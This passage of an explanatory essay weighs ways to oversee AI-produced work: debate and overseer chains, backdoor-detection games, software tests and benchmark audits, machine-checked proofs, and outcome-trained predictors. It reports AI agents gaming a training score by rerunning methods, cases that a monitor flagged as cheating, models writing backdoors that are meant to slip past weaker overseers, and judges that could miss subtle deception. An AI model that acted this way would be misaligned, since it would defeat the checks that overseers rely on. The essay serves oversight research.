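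The projections allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every link has to succeed, so three links that each work 90% of the time give a chain that works 73% of the time. The rates in the table are based on the best number of links for each game, and they fall further as the gap grows.

A judge who picked a side at random in debate would be right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. Debate's 51.7% success rate is far higher than the other games' rates, but a judge with that accuracy provides almost no information about which answer is correct.

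The backdoor result is the closest to code review, but it has limitations. In the games that Engels and colleagues ran, even the strongest attackers did not clearly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers, so the 10.0% comes from extrapolating the trends well beyond those results. More capable models were better at writing a backdoor that worked, but not at hiding it. The programs were short, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. The figures are projections of how badly oversight could scale if the trends continue, not failure rates for a real review system.

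### Judgement that splitting does not remove

Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the smaller questions will still be hard to judge. Suppose researchers want to know whether a new model secretly pursues goals of its own, and have studied a weaker model that they trained to do so. Experts may disagree about how much the experiment reveals about the new model, and splitting that question further may not help. If they give the experiment too much weight, any safety assessment that relies on it could be wrong.

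Splitting can still be worthwhile if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. A company could test this with questions that specialists can answer reliably, by comparing non-specialists' answers to each whole question with their answers to its parts. Bowkis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the parts are easier to judge in alignment research.

### Evidence that can fail together

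People can judge every part correctly and still combine the parts badly. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain pieces of evidence that may be wrong for the same reason. Debate treats a claim as a chain of deductions, so refuting one step refutes the claim. A safety assessment may instead rely on dozens of experiments, none of which is decisive. Irving and colleagues had earlier acknowledged a version of this difficulty and suggested that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They expected this to work when the pieces of evidence simply add up, but were unsure about other cases.

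Barnes and Christiano offer a partial remedy. Their debaters state how likely each claim is on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The probability that $n$ claims are all true is then

$$P(A_1,\dots,A_n)=P(A_1)\,P(A_2\mid A_1)\cdots P(A_n\mid A_1,\dots,A_{n-1})$$

This formula is correct however the claims depend on each other, but someone has to supply the probabilities. In the earlier example, each of ten papers has a 20% chance of being wrong, and all ten are wrong if a shared assumption is false, which has a 10% chance. If their other errors are independent, learning that one paper is wrong should raise the probability that the next is wrong from 20% to about 56%. A judge who assesses each paper separately cannot work out this increase.

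Comparing the papers two at a time may not be enough. Suppose each of three evaluations fails half the time, and any two fail together a quarter of the time, as independent evaluations would. All three could still fail together a quarter of the time, rather than an eighth of the time as they would if all three were independent.

These problems matter much less for an ordinary code change. If the challenger shows that the code can lose a payment, the engineer can reject the change for that bug alone. The engineer could still wrongly approve a change because several reassuring signs share a weakness. For instance, an agent that misunderstood the task may have written both the code and its tests. But the engineer can often remove that weakness, for example by writing a test without looking at the agent's work.

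Research papers fall between code changes and safety assessments. An incorrect step in a proof can invalidate a paper, just as a bug can invalidate a code change, so debate may work well for papers that rest on a proof. A paper that rests on several suggestive experiments is more like a safety assessment, because a reviewer has to decide how much the experiments support one another.

Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to reduce the number of pieces that people have to combine. An AI agent could select the few most important papers, but people would have to trust its choice. Alternatively, an agent could write a small number of new papers that capture the findings of a large body of research. The researchers would score these by how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from them. People could read the new papers much more carefully than the full collection. However,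 a high score would show only that the new papers preserve the original conclusions, including any that are wrong because of a shared assumption.

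## Checking artifacts against outcomes

An *outcome check* tests an artifact directly instead of relying on the opinions of reviewers, critics or debate judges. Engineers can run code, researchers can train a model and measure it, and a machine can verify a formal proof. Such a check can find flaws that reviewers tend to miss, because the result doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the work convincing. But each check tests something narrower than whether the work is sound, and a person has to choose what to test.

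### Running the code

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the test's author expects. If the program passes, it works on that input, and this is only weak evidence about the others. Suppose a program fails on one input in a thousand. The chance that it passes 3,000 tests with randomly chosen inputs is

$$(1-0.001)^{3000}\approx 0.05$$

A company whose program passes all 3,000 can therefore be fairly confident that it fails less often than that. But a program that fails on one input in a million would pass the same tests 99.7% of the time, and if it handled ten million payments a day, it would get about ten wrong each day. Random tests also give little protection against an attacker, who can look for the inputs that fail, or against a timing bug, which may appear only rarely.

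Tests can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard measure of coding ability, has 500 problems, each taken from an issue that developers had already fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the issue's description and the code from before the fix. Its solution must pass two sets of hidden tests, one for the fix and one to check that nothing else broke.

Three engineers reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified before it entered the benchmark, and the research institute Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious defects in 59.4%, or about 82 problems. The rate in the whole benchmark is probably lower because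 OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, but these 82 alone make up 16% of the benchmark.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working solution with a different function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One change to the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three issues, and the benchmark described one of them but tested all three.

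A model may pass such tests because it remembers the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not specify. The model's reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software might have a parameter of that name. OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes a similar audit of it.

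Unfair tests matter more as models improve. If the tests for 10% of a benchmark's problems reject every reasonable solution, those problems account for a fifth of the failures of a model that solves half the benchmark, but two thirds of the failures of a model that solves 85%. A company that reuses old tests to judge new code could have the same problem, because an engineer who writes tests for one change may test how that change works as well as what it achieves.

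### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

Code that passes its tests may still not be good enough to use. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change.

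The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores.

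In some cases the tests missed that the change did not fix the issue or that it broke other code. In others the code worked but was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Tests of what the program does cannot detect these problems, but maintainers care about them because they will have to read and modify the code later. A company would accept some working code that its engineers didn't want if it relied only on tests, and some attractive code that didn't work if it relied only on approval.

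The agents had only one attempt and received no feedback, so METR does not claim that they cannot write code that maintainers would accept. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old. However, METR made the review easier for the agents by asking the maintainers to ignore missing tests.

METR found little sign of the unfair tests that OpenAI reported. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one issue. Both results can be right, because METR's sample was small and OpenAI looked at problems that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely to show up.

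### Training a model and measuring it

Researchers test a new model design or training method by training a model with it and measuring how the model behaves. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that do this repeatedly with little human help. The agents run on Claude Opus 4.8 and try to reduce one of ten bad behaviours, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), in a small language model. For each attempt, an agent proposes a training method, trains the model for about half an hour, and receives a score.

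The score combines three to five public benchmarks for the behaviour. On each benchmark $b$, it measures how much of the distance to a perfect score the method covers:

$$\text{closed}(b)=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}$$

A method that raises a model from 0.4 to 0.7 covers half the distance to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions across benchmarks, which rewards improvement on every benchmark. A method that covers 40% of the distance on each of three benchmarks scores 0.4. One that covers 90%, 30% and 0% has the same ordinary average but scores 0.

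A method can score higher by fitting the particular benchmarks without changing the behaviour more broadly. Chen and colleagues therefore hid one benchmark for each behaviour from the agents. The top-scoring method outperformed the untrained model on this hidden benchmark in all ten cases. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over in this way.

Trying many methods also inflates the best score. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents' best result is the highest of about 150 noisy measurements. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by 2 points, the top scorer would look about 5 points better than it was. Some agents exploited this by rerunning the same method in the hope of a higher score. This accounted for 26 of the 39 cases of cheating that a monitor found in 1,601 attempts.

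A measurement can also be too imprecise to support the conclusion people want to draw. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. Each ability test had only 200 to 300 questions, so a drop usually had to exceed 11 to 13 percentage points for the check to catch it. The winning methods passed in all ten cases, even though they made the models worse at following instructions every time, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that abilities are unchanged.

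Some outcome checks include a judgement much like an approval predictor's. Chen and colleagues also tested their methods with Petri, an automated audit in which one model talks to the trained model and a judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge. The trained model did produce the behaviour, but the score depends on another model's judgement of it. If the judge misses a subtle kind of deception, a method that produces more of it could score well.

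### Proofs that a machine can check

Formal proof is the strictest kind of outcome check. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, an author writes the theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and the accepted axioms. A reader who trusts the kernel can know that the theorem is true without following its proof, even if a much more capable system wrote the proof.

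A Lean proof can contain shortcuts that weaken this guarantee. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the company noze about ten results that OpenAI had released earlier, lists several. An author can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Lean will still accept later steps that depend on it. The `native_decide` command relies on a compiler for part of the checking, so readers have to trust more software. The main files for the ten results contained neither shortcut, which anyone can check by searching the files.

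A program cannot check as easily whether the formal theorem matches what people meant. Suppose a researcher wants to prove that every fast algorithm for some problem uses a lot of memory, but writes a definition of "fast" that no algorithm can satisfy. The formal statement is then true because it covers no cases. Lean will accept a correct proof of it, but the researcher learns nothing about real algorithms from that proof.

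A person therefore has to read the formal statement and every definition it depends on. This is usually much less work than checking the whole proof, since a theorem with a thousand-page proof may take only a few lines to state. But definitions can depend on other definitions, and a mistake in one may be hard to see. Reviewers can test a definition by proving simple facts about it. For example, they can test a definition of "fast algorithm" by proving that at least one familiar algorithm meets it.

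Lean doesn't show whether a theorem is new or important either. Mathematicians also care whether a paper credits earlier work, and Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports objections to OpenAI's conduct over the same ten results.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems and form 372 families of related results. Most results came from one fixed procedure and took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The exceptions included a proof of part of the Hodge conjecture and a result about the Riemann zeta function that people had edited for readability.

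OpenAI announced the earlier ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, where it promised a Lean proof for each. The October release had Lean proofs for only about 42% of the main results, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). For the others, readers had only a written argument and OpenAI's warning that some of the results might contain errors.

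Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than a day after releasing them. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related papers. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to correct their proofs, statements, assumptions and citations.

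Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. If an internal audit found the error, OpenAI could have held the papers back until the audit was finished.

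Three withdrawals out of 722 papers do not show that the rest are right, because mathematicians need much longer than a day to check this much work. Late in November, Infobae reported that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable. He also expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worried mainly about results that had no Lean proof.

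Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. This would help readers judge the unformalised papers, because the number of false proofs depends on how many problems the model attempted. Suppose a model attempts 4,000 problems, solves 400, and writes a convincing but false proof for 1% of the rest. Those 36 false proofs are about 8% of the proofs that look right. At a rate of 5%, the share is 31%. A reader who sees only the apparent successes cannot tell these cases apart.

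The quality of the writing varied too. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters that he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them. An approval predictor trained on mathematicians' reactions might well reject such a paper, even if Lean had confirmed its main theorem. Checking the outcome here protects good work from reviewers who judge it by its presentation.

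A formal proof may not verify the argument in the paper it accompanies. In September OpenAI published a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the paper's argument. Hansen thinks the Lean code still contains a valid solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

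If Hansen is right, the problem is solved, but mathematicians who study the paper to learn the method are reading an argument that no machine has checked. Someone who uses a formal proof therefore has to check that the formal theorem matches the question people care about and, if they want to rely on the written explanation, that the explanation matches the formal proof.

Specialists are now doing some of this work. In late October OpenAI released a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how quickly any algorithm can solve a basic problem in logic. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that the result came with a Lean proof, and that the group studying it includes two of the people who proposed the hypothesis. Those two should be especially good at telling whether the formal statement expresses what they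 meant. The group stressed that its involvement does not certify the result.

### Learning from outcomes instead of opinions

Outcome checks can be too slow to use on every artifact. A company cannot wait a year to see which of last night's four thousand changes cause trouble. But it can train a predictor on past changes, labeling each one by whether it later caused a failure instead of by the reviewer's verdict. The central score in Meta's RADAR system is based on this idea.

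The log loss works as before, so with enough data the best prediction is the frequency of recorded failures. If reviewers tend to approve changes that later crash the service, the model can learn to predict the crashes even if no engineer understands why they happen.

The record still misses some failures. The first row of the table repeats the reviewers' objection rates from the earlier example. The second row gives invented chances that the company notices a failure within a year and traces it to the change, including a small chance that it wrongly blames a sound change.

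| | Missing error check | Timing bug | Privacy leak | Sound change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer objects | 60% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Company records a failure | 90% | 60% | 2% | 1% |

Training on outcomes helps a great deal with the timing bug, which most reviewers miss but which eventually causes visible trouble. It helps very little with the privacy leak, because nobody may ever notice it. Outcome rates for leaks and sound changes differ so little that the company would need more than a thousand changes of each kind to detect the difference with reasonable confidence.

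Outcomes are also missing for work that nobody used. If engineers reject a change, the company never finds out whether it would have caused a failure, so its outcome records cover only approved changes. A model trained on these records may give poor estimates for the kinds of change that reviewers usually reject. The company could run some rejected changes in a test environment, but this would miss failures that happen only with real users.

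Research results can provide similar training data. Chen and colleagues required each agent to write a short paper describing its method before it trained a model. The system locked this paper before the agent saw any results, so the agent could not change the description to fit them. Each of the 1,601 attempts therefore pairs a description with a measured score, which is close to what an outcome predictor needs. A model trained on such records could suggest which new methods are worth an experiment, though its predictions would reflect any weakness in the benchmarks.

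Citation counts, which Tong and colleagues used to train their judge, are closer to delayed approval than to outcomes. They contain some information about outcomes, since researchers may stop using a method after it fails for them. But they also reflect how fashionable a topic is, and a field can keep citing work that shares its mistaken assumptions, such as the existence of the aether.

### From checkable work to the rest

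Some important work cannot be checked well against outcomes. A company might hope that a model trained on work with known outcomes will also judge this work well. Some skill plausibly carries over, because a model that has learned to predict the results of thousands of experiments may have learned a lot about what makes an experiment informative.

Bowkis and colleagues describe this hope in terms of a *true task*, the task people want a model to do, and a *training proxy*, a related task that is easier to train on. In one example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty evaluations. To predict these results well, a model might have to understand what drives other models' behaviour, and that understanding would also help it design a good experiment.

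But the proxy rewards only predicting those evaluations. If the evaluators mistake cautious wording for honesty, a model can predict their evaluations very well by learning about cautious wording. According to Bowkis and colleagues, the larger difficulty is that nobody can measure whether the skill has carried over to the true task without some way to judge that task.

Suppose two predictors are both right about 90% of the changes whose outcomes are known. One has learned to trace what a change does, while the other has learned that changes tend to work when their authors have tested them thoroughly. On changes that no one can test, the first might be right 85% of the time and the second only 50%. Because they score the same on known outcomes, a company would need other evidence to choose between them.

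Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward. Researchers could learn enough about how models generalise to predict when a skill will carry over. Or they could get better at judging the true task, for example with debate or assisted review, and use those judgements to test the proxy. The second approach still needs better human judgement, but it might need much less of it, since people would have to judge only enough cases to check the model.

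Bowkis and colleagues don't think that models' success in areas such as creative writing shows that training on checkable tasks will be enough. People can easily judge whether a piece of writing is good, so models could have learned to write well directly from human feedback. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest experiments on research questions that were settled after a model's training data ends. Researchers could ask the model to make the judgements that were difficult at the time, then compare its answers with what later work found. This would be a useful test, but questions that later work settled may be easier than those that remain open.

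Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because he would start by automating empirical alignment research, where experiments and sometimes formal methods help people recognise good work. He also expects companies to have strong commercial reasons to solve the same evaluation problems in other fields. If AI systems could do empirical alignment research as well as the best human experts, they could run a huge number of experiments on evaluation itself. They might test forms of debate, study how models generalise, or develop better tools for examining what happens inside a model.

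Those methods could then help people evaluate conceptual research, for which there are no decisive experiments. Some would help people judge the research itself, and others the process that produced it. For example, people who cannot tell whether an argument is correct may still have evidence that the system that produced it has been careful and honest on similar work. Carlsmith's plan also requires research only at the level of top human experts, which he thinks is considerably easier to evaluate than strongly superhuman research.

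Bowkis and colleagues could accept much of this and still object to the last step, because an oversight method that works on questions with known answers might not generalise to questions without them. In most sciences, people would eventually discover the failure and correct it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research lacks a safe way to do this, because a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Carlsmith acknowledges that a safety case is partly conceptual even when the evidence comes from experiments, and that nobody yet knows how much oversight methods will achieve.

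Chen and colleagues found support for the first part of Carlsmith's plan. They compared the agents' methods with ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The agents' best method outperformed the best human idea on all seven behaviours for which people had contributed ideas. The comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the human researchers could not. But starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results, which suggests that they did not need people to give them a direction.

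Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a more powerful model. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, from before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best version Sonnet 5 had produced scored 65% on an audit of all ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of audit to choose between its attempts, so part of the improvement may be specific to that audit.

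In all these experiments, people had already decided what to measure. Chen and colleagues note that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Agents working on these failures would have no score to improve. Other failures might appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each experiment much slower. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

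Researchers could test the next part of Carlsmith's plan with similar agents. They could have the agents improve a method for helping non-specialists judge research in one field, using specialists' answers to score each attempt. They could then try the method with non-specialists in a field the agents had never worked on, where other specialists knew the answers. If the method failed there, it would be hard to justify trusting it on questions no specialist can answer.
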